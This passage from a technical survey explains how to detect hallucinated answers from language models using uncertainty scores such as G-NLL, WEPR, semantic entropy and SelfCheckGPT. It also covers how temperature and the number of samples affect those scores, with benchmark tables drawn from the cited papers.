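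The derivation starts with a penalty for each answer the model might produce. If the penalty is the answer's negative log probability, its average over the model's samples is the entropy over whole answers, which a program can only estimate by sampling many answers. Aichberger and colleagues use a simpler penalty, which is 0 for the most probable answer, y*, and 1 for any other. Its average is 1 − p(y*). Using −ln p(y*) instead ranks answers in the same order and is easier to compute.

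Finding y* exactly would mean searching an astronomical number of strings. Greedy decoding gives an approximation:

G-NLL = −Σ ln (highest token probability at step t)

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. In the two-token example from Mattei and Loureiro, it picks the first token with probability 0.51 and ends with an answer whose probability is about 0.26, while the best answer starting with the 0.49 token has a probability of about 0.49. Aichberger and colleagues tested how well greedy decoding approximates the highest answer probability on 2,000 small artificial distributions, with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and four-token answers, for which they could compute the true values. Greedy decoding usually came close, whereas entropy estimates still varied substantially after several samples.

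The full expression from which G-NLL is derived also contains a term for missing knowledge, which compares the model with other models that the training data would support equally well. G-NLL omits this term because it is too hard to estimate. It therefore measures only the spread within one model's distribution, and a wrong answer that the model gives consistently scores well.

G-NLL was tested on trivia, simple maths and search-engine questions, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The rival methods each used ten samples. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with short-phrase answers graded by word overlap, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.838 and the best ten-sample method had 0.814. When a language model graded the same kind of answers, the figures were 0.722 and 0.709, a gap that was not statistically significant. With full-sentence answers, also graded by a language model,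 G-NLL dropped to 0.615. Full sentences add tokens that have nothing to do with the answer, so G-NLL users have good reason to ask for short answers.

The method needs greedy decoding together with raw, not adjusted, log probabilities.

### Dividing by length, and how the scores compare

Researchers disagree about whether to normalise scores for length. Kadavath and colleagues averaged the token log probabilities instead of summing them, because harder programming problems need longer solutions and a sum would partly measure length. Aichberger and colleagues object that the average no longer estimates the probability of the most probable answer.

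Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared fourteen scores, including several that need repeated samples. For question answering, they averaged the results over several judges, meaning language models that grade answers against a reference, and counted how often each score finished in the top three. These are the results for the scores that need only one answer:

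| Score | Share of top-three finishes |
|---|---|
| G-NLL | 38% |
| Length of the answer | 31% |
| P(True) | 25% |
| Perplexity | 13% |
| Lowest token log probability | 13% |
| TokenSAR | 6% |

G-NLL performed best, but the three people who proposed it also wrote this comparison with one other co-author, so an independent test would carry more weight. Answer length, which uses no probabilities, beat most of the other scores. Part of G-NLL's lead over perplexity may therefore come from length, because G-NLL sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens, while perplexity is based on their average.

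Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that length normalisation does harm in practically every setting except the detection of scrambled input text, but their own question-answering results only partly support this. Semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning, ranked in the top three 56% of the time with length normalisation and 13% without it. The case against dividing by length is stronger for scores based on a single answer.

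Results also depended on the task. G-NLL did well on longer outputs in code generation, while P(True) did not stand out on any task. Weighting tokens by relevance made results worse in most settings.

### Learning the score from graded answers

A team with graded answers can train a program to combine the signals instead of choosing one formula. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, designed for APIs that list only the top few tokens.

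Their starting point is the entropy production rate (EPR), the mean token entropy in bits, computed from the K listed tokens without rescaling their probabilities. They measured how much probability the list leaves out on 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. With ten listed tokens, the median missing probability was below 0.0001, but the loss can be much larger at the uncertain positions.

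The learned version, WEPR, splits the entropy by rank. At each position, the program computes −p log₂ p separately for the most probable token, the second most probable, and so on. For each rank, it records the mean over the answer and the largest value at any position, which is meant to catch a single doubtful token, like the digit in the drug dose. With K at 15, this produces 30 numbers per answer, and logistic regression learns a weight for each from answers labelled right or wrong.

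The training questions came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. A judge model labelled the answers, and human annotators agreed with it on 95.7% of 1,333 cases. The comparison included HalluDetect, which is also trained and uses one answer, and SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten sampled answers. The table gives the AUROC for each method. The last column shows results for the detector trained on TriviaQA on a different question set, WebQuestions.

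| Model | EPR | WEPR | HalluDetect | SelfCheckGPT | WEPR on WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.790 | 0.648 |
| Falcon3 10B | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.790 | 0.701 | 0.732 |
| Phi-4 14.7B | 0.782 | 0.854 | 0.838 | 0.714 | 0.666 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.811 | 0.726 |

WEPR, the trained version of EPR, outperformed both plain EPR and the ten-sample method on every model. It scored an answer in about 80 microseconds, while SelfCheckGPT took at least 10 seconds. On Falcon3, performance levelled off at about eight to ten listed tokens, and lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 changed the AUROC by less than 0.01.

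WEPR scored lower on WebQuestions for every model. Its lead over untrained EPR also shrank for three of the four, most sharply for Phi-4, from 0.072 to 0.014. For Ministral, the lead grew from 0.044 to 0.072. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar problem with another trained score, P(IK), which estimates, before the model answers, whether it knows the answer. When trained on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on a missing-word task. When they added that task to the training data, its AUROC on the task rose to 0.853.

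WEPR transferred better to a test on company accounts. Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about an 81-page annual report and had each model answer them with and without the relevant pages. The detector trained on trivia distinguished the two sets of answers with an AUROC between 0.818 and 0.936. It is therefore promising for systems that search documents before answering, since a high score could trigger another search. But the test covered only one report, and it measured how well the detector identified missing pages, which are easier to detect than false answers.

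Moslonka and colleagues also found false alarms when a model was uncertain about style or phrasing, especially in the first few words. They studied short factual answers from models with 8 to 24 billion parameters and did not test larger models such as GPT-5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the documentation of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A team that wants to score answers from GPT-6 Sol, at the one effort setting where it returns log probabilities, will therefore probably need to grade its answers to questions the team has chosen first.

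## Choosing the temperature and the number of samples

Scoring a single answer requires token probabilities, which many of the strongest models don't return. Comparing several answers to the same question requires only their text, but the user must choose the number of samples and, where the provider allows it, the temperature. Both choices affect the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most common answer, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing them.

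### How temperature changes agreement

Suppose a one-token answer has two candidates, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. The probability that five samples all agree is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or 17%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to 0.84 and 0.16, which raises the chance that all five agree to 43%.

| Temperature | Probability of the leading answer | Five samples all agree | Ten samples all agree |
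|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 43% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 17% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 9% | 0.7% |

Five identical answers at temperature 0.2 reveal very little, because this question would produce them 93% of the time despite the model's doubt.

A very high temperature, by contrast, creates disagreement even on questions the model can answer. Suppose the right answer to one question has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, and 100 stray tokens have 0.001 each. On a second question, two rival answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, with the same 100 stray tokens. The table gives the chance that two samples match.

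| Temperature | Known answer | Two rival answers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 82% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 52% | 48 |
| 1 | 81% | 41% | 40 |
| 2 | 6% | 5% | 1 |

At temperature 0.1, the second rival answer almost disappears. At temperature 2, the stray tokens have 77% of the probability on the first question, so the answers to both questions look like guesses. The best temperature is somewhere in between, but it depends on how much probability the model gives to stray tokens, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

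### What the published sweeps found

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the widest range of temperatures. Its method takes the model's internal vectors for ten sampled answers and estimates how many distinct directions the vectors point in. More directions suggest more distinct meanings. The researchers ran Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model from 2023, on four question sets. The table gives the average AUROC for their method and for the best of five others.

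| Temperature | Effective rank | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.677 | 0.703 |
| 0.5 | 0.777 | 0.768 |
| 1.0 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| 2.0 | 0.644 | 0.664 |

Detection was about equally good at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0 and much worse at 0.1 and 2.0. At those two extremes, the best other method was a relative of P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. That method was less affected, probably because it depends less on how the samples vary. Wang and colleagues tested nothing between 1.0 and 2.0, so their results don't show where the decline starts.

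Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, tested a narrower range on LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with trivia questions and ten samples each. These are the AUROC values before any fine-tuning:

| Detector | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| SelfCheckGPT (how many samples support the main answer) | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |
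| Degree of uncertainty (how closely the samples match one another) | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.870 |
| Predictive entropy (average log probability) | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

The differences for semantic entropy are too small to justify choosing one temperature over another. When Hu and colleagues ran the detector at temperature 1.0 with three random seeds, it averaged 0.815, compared with 0.821 in the sweep. SelfCheckGPT's improvement of 0.032 is more convincing because its results at temperature 1.0 differed by only 0.015 between the two experiments.

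Even that trend may not hold for a modified version of the same model. After Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with DoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the degree-of-uncertainty score fell from 0.892 at temperature 0.6 to 0.874 at temperature 1.0.

The best temperature can also depend on the questions. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on seven datasets and varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. They report the clearest contrast for a classifier they trained on graded answers, using both token probabilities and differences in meaning.

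| Dataset | AUROC at 0.5 | AUROC at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (questions with several valid answers) | 0.700 | 0.461 |
| HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) | 0.634 | 0.706 |

On HotpotQA, the share of questions on which all samples had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, which gave the classifier more disagreement to use. On AmbigQA, however, detection was best at the temperature where the samples agreed most often.

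A likely explanation is that disagreement on AmbigQA often comes from ambiguity in the question. For example, one question is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. More randomness may produce more of these valid answers without exposing more errors.

Each of these datasets has only about 200 questions. At the default temperature of 1.0, Pawar and colleagues' 95% intervals typically extended about 0.1 on either side of the AUROC. The HotpotQA difference of 0.072 could therefore be due to chance, while the AmbigQA drop of 0.239 is less likely to be.

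The sweeps support starting with a temperature between 0.5 and 1.0 and testing a few values on graded questions from the intended task. Temperature 1 is a convenient default because, without truncation, the share of samples that give a particular answer estimates the model's probability for it.

### What extra samples add

Suppose a program compares one main answer with n samples and finds no disagreement. Let d be the probability that a new sample would disagree. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − d)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on d:

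d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 45% with five samples and 26% with ten. The last two columns of the table show how often n samples would include at least one disagreement if each sample had a 10% or 30% chance of disagreeing.

| Samples | Upper bound on d after no disagreement | Detects a 10% chance of disagreement | Detects a 30% chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% | 66% |
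| 5 | 45% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 14% | 88% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the main answer is separate from the samples. If one of five samples is also used as the main answer, only four comparisons remain and the bound rises to 53%.

The bound applies only at the temperature used to draw the samples. For a question with two possible one-token answers, a disagreement probability of 26% at temperature 0.5 corresponds to 37% at temperature 1. The bound also does not rule out an error that the model repeats consistently.

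Partial agreement gives an equally imprecise estimate of how often the model produces an answer. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 35% to 93%. Small differences in agreement between two questions therefore mean little, and halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

In practice, the gains from sampling more than about ten answers have been modest. Wang and colleagues measured their effective-rank method with 10, 15 and 20 samples on four datasets. The average AUROC was:

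| Model | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.764 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.755 | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.777 | 0.778 | 0.788 |

Doubling the number of samples raised the average score by 0.004 to 0.019, but the score fell on some datasets. Pawar and colleagues tried 3 to 20 samples. Ten gave the highest average AUROC across six text datasets, although the best number differed between datasets.

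### Reducing the cost

The output for ten samples costs roughly ten times as much as the output for one. A program can send the requests at the same time to reduce the wait, but the user still pays for every token, including any reasoning tokens. If each answer needs 2,000 reasoning tokens, ten samples use 20,000.

Sampling is unnecessary when the whole answer is one token, such as a multiple-choice letter, and the API returns log probabilities. One request then gives the probabilities of the candidates, such as 0.7 and 0.3, which ten samples could only estimate. This doesn't work if the model reasons before answering.

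For longer answers, people who run their own models can avoid repeating some of the computation. In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed that samples often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". The network computes the same logits after the same text, so their program stores the results and reuses them until the new sample diverges from earlier ones. This reuse does not change the sampling distribution.

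Gao and colleagues added two shortcuts that do alter the distribution. When a stored token is the most probable choice and has a probability above 0.8, the program reuses it instead of sampling again. The program also lowers the temperature for tokens that seem to add little to the answer, which makes the samples more likely to share wording.

With all three steps, generation ran 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct across four question sets. The average AUROC of seven detectors fell by no more than 0.005 for any combination of model and dataset. Individual detectors sometimes lost more. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.601 on one combination, although Gao and colleagues report that the largest reduction in their experiments was 2.9%.

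In a separate comparison, reusing stored results without the shortcuts let the program skip the network computation for 56.9% of tokens, with an AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.701 without reuse. Adding the two shortcuts raised the share to 66.8% and lowered AUROC to 0.697. Most of the reduction in computation therefore came from reusing stored results, which doesn't affect the samples but takes extra memory.

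A program can also use fewer samples by stopping once the remaining answers can't change the decision. Suppose it draws up to ten samples and flags the main answer unless at least eight agree with it. It can stop at the third disagreement, when a flag is certain, or at the eighth agreement, when the answer is certain to pass. This takes about 4.3 samples on average if each sample has a 70% chance of disagreeing, and about 8.2 if the chance is 2%.

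Stopping after only a few matching samples saves more computation but lets through more uncertain answers. If two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, the first three samples all give the more likely answer 34% of the time. A program that accepted the answer after those three samples would fail to flag about a third of such questions.

Early stopping also distorts the agreement rate. One disagreement in two samples gives the same 50% rate as five in ten, but it is much weaker evidence. A team that wants to compare rates across questions should draw the same number of samples for each question.

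### The effect of top-p

Top-p, which restricts the decoder to the most probable tokens, can remove the stray tokens that cause needless disagreement between samples. In the illustration with 100 stray tokens, a top-p of 0.9 at temperature 1 leaves only the right answer on the first question, so every sample matches. On the second question, it leaves the two rival answers. Their rescaled probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44, so two samples match 51% of the time. The gap between the two questions' match rates grows from 40 to 49 percentage points.

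Top-p can remove a real alternative. When two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a top-p of 0.7 leaves only the first. Every sample then agrees, and drawing more of them can't reveal the second answer.

A low temperature makes top-p more likely to exclude an alternative answer if the software applies temperature before top-p. At temperature 0.5, the leading answer's probability rises to 0.84, so a top-p of 0.8 excludes an alternative that it would have kept at temperature 1. Leaving top-p at or near 1 is safer for detecting doubt. A top-p of 0.99 excludes only alternatives in the last 1% of probability, and an alternative with a 1% probability would appear in ten samples less than 10% of the time anyway.

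### Checking one main answer against the samples

A common design is to generate the answer the user receives at a low temperature, often by greedy decoding, then draw several samples at a higher temperature and measure how well they support that answer. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, greedy decoding always returns the more likely answer, and on average 70% of samples at temperature 1 support it.

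The program needs to compare the samples with the main answer as well as with one another. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, as in Mattei and Loureiro's two-token example. The samples may then agree fairly well on a different answer, which is a reason to doubt the main one.

CoCoA, one of the methods Pawar and colleagues compared, combines this check with token probabilities. It multiplies the main answer's negative log probability by the average difference in meaning between that answer and the samples. CoCoA needs no training on graded answers, and it had the best or joint-best AUROC in 7 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. Its weakness is that when all the samples closely match the main answer, the product is close to zero even if the token probabilities are low.

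Generating the main answer separately also means that the sampling temperature can't affect its accuracy. Otherwise it can matter a good deal. Suppose a model answers many one-token questions, always with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and is well calibrated, so the leading answer is right on 70% of them and the other answer on the remaining 30%. If the user receives a single sample, its expected accuracy depends on the temperature as follows:

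| Temperature | Accuracy when the leading answer is right | Accuracy when the other answer is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 64% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 54% |

Lowering the temperature improves accuracy in this example only because the leading answer is right more often than its rival. On questions where the leading answer is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the model repeat that wrong answer more consistently.

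This calculation doesn't determine the best temperature for longer answers or reasoning, where an early greedy choice can lead to a worse conclusion. For such tasks, a team should measure both the accuracy of the delivered answers and the detector's AUROC. If each sampled answer is also the one being graded, changing the temperature changes which answers are right, which makes it hard to separate the effect on the answers from the effect on the detector.

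### When the temperature is fixed

Users of models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 can't set the temperature, so they can't generate a greedy main answer. They can approximate one by drawing several samples and taking the most common answer. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time at temperature 1, the first will be the most common answer in five samples 84% of the time, and in nine samples 90% of the time.

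When the program picks the most common answer, that answer's agreement rate is biased upwards. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the most common one has an average agreement rate of 69% in five samples and 62% in ten. A model that is only guessing between two answers can therefore reach a rate of 60% or 70%, and more guesses will pass a threshold chosen for ten samples if the program later draws only five.

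The program can avoid this bias by choosing the main answer from one set of samples and measuring its support in a second set. This requires more samples, but when the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the main answer's support then averages 50%, whatever the number of samples.

A fixed temperature still allows useful comparisons between questions, since they all share the same setting. But it makes comparisons between models unreliable, because a provider may not disclose the temperature or truncation it uses. A team that switches models should choose the threshold again using graded answers from the new model, even if the number of samples stays the same.

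## Measuring whether repeated answers agree

Once a program has several answers to the same question, it has to determine which ones count as the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. For sentences, the program usually needs a second model to compare meanings, and that model's mistakes affect the agreement score.

### Counting votes on short answers

For short answers, a program can measure agreement as follows:

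1. Extract the final answer from each sample, for example by having the model end with "The answer is" and reading what follows.
2. Normalise the answers. The program ignores capital letters and stray punctuation, writes numbers, dates and units in one format, and replaces known aliases with a single name.
3. Count the votes, and report the most common answer with its agreement rate.

Careless normalisation can merge different answers. Deleting all punctuation turns 1.5 into 15, and deleting units makes 42 miles match 42 kilometres. Refusals should be counted separately, because ten replies of "I don't know" agree perfectly without answering the question.

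Vote counting became popular as a way to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason in writing before answering, sampled 40 reasoning chains per question, and took the most common final answer. One question asked for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles, while two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, through different reasoning.

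On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The agreement rate also correlated strongly with accuracy on these problems, so the researchers suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

Weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of its reasoning chain and answer gave 74.1% accuracy, almost the same as plain voting, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its chains. Agreement among the final answers therefore provided information that the average token probability did not.

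The agreement rate measures only how often the most common answer appears. Ten samples split 5, 3, 2 and ten split 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 both have a rate of 50%, but their entropies are 1.03 and 1.50 nats. Entropy is the better choice if it matters how the remaining samples are spread.

### Why comparing strings fails

Vote counting breaks down when the answers are sentences, because each wording counts as a separate answer. In this invented example, a program asks two questions ten times each:

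| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Samples | When was this person born? | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | 4 | 3 July | 5 |
| It was George Eliot | 3 | 15 June | 3 |
| The author is George Eliot | 2 | 1 January | 2 |
| George Eliot wrote it | 1 | | |

If the program treats every distinct string as a different answer, the entropy is 1.28 nats for the author question and 1.03 for the birthday question, so the author question looks more doubtful even though the model answered it correctly every time and guessed at the birthday. Grouping the answers by meaning lowers the author entropy to 0 and leaves the birthday entropy at 1.03, so the birthday question now correctly looks more doubtful. The agreement rate rises from 40% to 100% for the author and stays at 50% for the birthday.

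### Calculating semantic entropy

Semantic entropy automates this grouping. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at OATML published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024. The revised method works like this:

1. **Sample.** The program draws several answers. OATML used ten, at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50. It drew one more at temperature 0.1 to serve as the main answer, which it graded.
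2. **Compare.** A language model judges whether each of two answers entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. The judge also sees the question, because "Paris" alone is not a statement that can entail anything.
3. **Cluster.** The program compares each answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches none of them, it starts a new one.
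4. **Weight.** With log probabilities, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and divides by the total for all clusters. Without them, it uses the share of samples in each cluster, a version called discrete semantic entropy.
5. **Calculate the entropy.** The score is −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the weight of cluster c.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a precise answer entails a vague one. "She was born on 3 July 1950" entails "She was born in 1950", but not the reverse.

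For example, suppose three of five answers name George Eliot and have length-normalised probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The other two name Jane Austen and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The clusters total 2.1 and 0.5, so their weights are 0.81 and 0.19, and the semantic entropy is 0.49 nats. With counts alone, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67 nats.

The two versions detect errors about equally well. In the effective-rank experiments on three older open models, Wang and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.774 with token probabilities and 0.747 to 0.775 with counts alone. Users of text-only APIs therefore lose little by using counts.

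Comparing the answers takes computation beyond that needed to sample them. With ten answers, the program makes 9 comparisons if all of them match and 45 if none do, and each comparison requires two entailment judgements. OATML recommends about five samples for ordinary use and estimates that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer.

### The effect of a small sample on the entropy

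Estimates of semantic entropy from a small number of samples are too low when a model has many possible answers. If a model guesses evenly among 365 birthdays, the true entropy is 5.90 nats, but ten samples can give an estimate of at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, cites a finding from the same year that both the probability-based and count-based versions underestimate the true value.

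One correction uses the same idea as the estimate of unseen birthdays in the training data. As Pawar and colleagues describe it, the program estimates the total number of meanings as

KN / (N − n₁)

where K is the number of clusters found, N is the number of samples, and n₁ is the number of clusters with only one member. Suppose ten answers form clusters of 5, 3, 1 and 1. The formula gives 4 × 10 / 8, or 5, which suggests that the samples missed one meaning. If every answer is different, the denominator is zero and the program needs another estimate. If every answer matches, the formula returns 1, so it cannot reveal an alternative when the samples contain no sign of one.

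Scores are also hard to compare when they come from different numbers of samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a paper on deciding when to pass a question to another model, divides the entropy by ln k, where k is the number of samples, so that the score always runs from 0 to 1. This helps when all the answers differ, because the score is then 1 for any k. But when only a few answers are possible, dividing by ln k can make the score depend on the number of samples. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69 nats with either four or ten samples, but the divided score is 0.50 with four and 0.30 with ten. Drawing the same number of samples for every question is still the better solution.

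### What the *Nature* study found

OATML tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and maths word problems (SVAMP). It used six models, which were chat or instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 test questions from each set in full sentences, and GPT-4 graded the responses against reference answers.

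The table gives the average AUROC over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread over clusters of meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its main answer is true, after seeing its own samples and up to 20 graded examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread over exact strings, using length-normalised probabilities | 0.691 |
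| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on graded answers, using the model's internal vectors | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which raised the AUROC by about 0.1 over naive entropy. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needed no training. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it might trail semantic entropy by less on stronger models.

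The AUROC counts every wrong answer, including stable errors, which semantic entropy isn't designed to catch. OATML therefore regards the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

The test conditions may have favored the method, though. OATML withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions to make the models confabulate more, because with the passages they made too few mistakes for a useful test. The results therefore don't show how well semantic entropy would detect errors in a system that gives the model relevant documents.

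### Checking claims in biographies

A paragraph contains many claims, so two paragraphs rarely have the same meaning. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the model may present the same facts in a different order. For example, the next sentence might mention a person's family in one sample and their profession in another.

OATML avoided the problem by turning each claim into questions. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers extracted 150 claims and found that 45 were false. For each claim, the program did the following:

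1. It generated six questions that the claim might answer.
2. It asked GPT-4 each question three times, requesting a few words at most.
3. It calculated discrete semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim.
4. It averaged the six entropies.

If more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigned the maximum entropy. Without this rule, repeated refusals would have looked like agreement.

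This method had a higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true and using a version of P(True) adapted to the task. But when the program rejected more than the 20% of claims with the highest scores, P(True) left a slightly more accurate set.

Badly targeted questions were the main source of error. The method is also expensive, since it takes 18 new answers to check one claim.

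### How clustering errors change the score

A judge can mistakenly split one meaning into several clusters, which raises the entropy, or merge different meanings into one cluster, which lowers it.

In one example from OATML's study, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the date 1 October 1998, while others gave only the year. The judge wrongly put them in separate clusters, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation. If ten samples were evenly divided between the date and the year, this mistake would raise the entropy from 0 to 0.69 nats.

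OATML also describes a wrong merge. When asked what encephalitis inflames, a model gave both "brain" and "central nervous system", and the judge marked them as equivalent. The difference wouldn't matter in many conversations, but here it determines whether the answer is right. A wrong merge is more dangerous than a wrong split because it can hide an error, while a wrong split usually leads to an unnecessary check.

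The order of the answers can also affect the clusters, because a model that judges one pair at a time can be inconsistent across pairs. Suppose the model judges that A matches B and B matches C, but that A does not match C, which true equivalence would not allow. If the program starts with B, all three answers end up in one cluster and the entropy is 0. If it starts with A, C forms its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

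Replacing the entailment judge with a similarity threshold doesn't remove these errors. Many programs convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings are close enough. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by shared pairs of consecutive words, and on 79% when Liu used embeddings.

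The choice of grouping method can therefore nearly double the number of questions with no measured disagreement. OATML advises anyone who plans to use semantic entropy to first read some clusters from their own application. The best examples are pairs that differ in one important detail, such as a digit, a date or the word "not". Asking for short answers also helps, because an extra detail in one answer is enough to break two-way entailment.

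### Results on newer models

Semantic entropy has done much worse in some later tests. Pawar and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.4 and found AUROCs between 0.481 and 0.624 across seven datasets, with an average of 0.55. The correction for unseen meanings changed the AUROC by no more than 0.025 on any dataset.

The main reason is that the samples often agreed on a wrong answer. Among wrong answers, the share with all samples in one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Semantic entropy is 0 in all these cases, just as it is when the model repeats a correct answer.

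These results aren't directly comparable with those in *Nature*. Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by embedding similarity instead of entailment, and their financial questions often depended on a single figure or name, which embeddings can miss. They also included the SQuAD passages that OATML had left out. GPT-5.4 returns log probabilities only with reasoning switched off, so the results don't cover answers it gives after reasoning.

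Liu used entailment and still found AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51 on 200 TruthfulQA questions. Enlarging the entailment model from 70 million to 435 million parameters made almost no difference. TruthfulQA is a difficult test for any measure of disagreement because a model may have learned a popular misconception and repeat it every time. Token entropy, which needs only one answer, scored 0.52 on the full set. The language model that labelled the answers also agreed only moderately with labels based on TruthfulQA's reference answers, and random grading errors push an AUROC towards 0.5.

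Post-training is one explanation for the high agreement. In Liu's comparison, all ten answers formed one cluster on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and on 28.5% for the post-trained version. But the figure was only 5.5% for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

Semantic entropy still worked well in Hu and colleagues' trivia test on LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, with AUROCs above 0.81. A team can check whether it will work on its own questions by sampling answers to a few hundred of them and counting how many wrong answers have an entropy of 0. Any threshold low enough to catch those errors would also flag every other question.

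### SelfCheckGPT

Semantic entropy gives a question one score, regardless of which answer the user receives. If nine of ten samples agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.33 nats whether the user sees the majority answer or the exception.

SelfCheckGPT scores the delivered answer instead. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, generated a main passage at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, then checked how well the samples supported each sentence of the main passage. They tried five ways of making the comparison:

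| Variant | How it scores a sentence |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | Finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages the similarities, and subtracts the result from 1 |
| Question answering | Writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence, answers them using the main passage and then each sample, and measures how often the answers differ |
| n-gram | Builds a simple model from word counts in the passages, and checks how improbable the sentence's words are under it |
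| NLI | Uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and averages the results |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, scores "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and averages the results |

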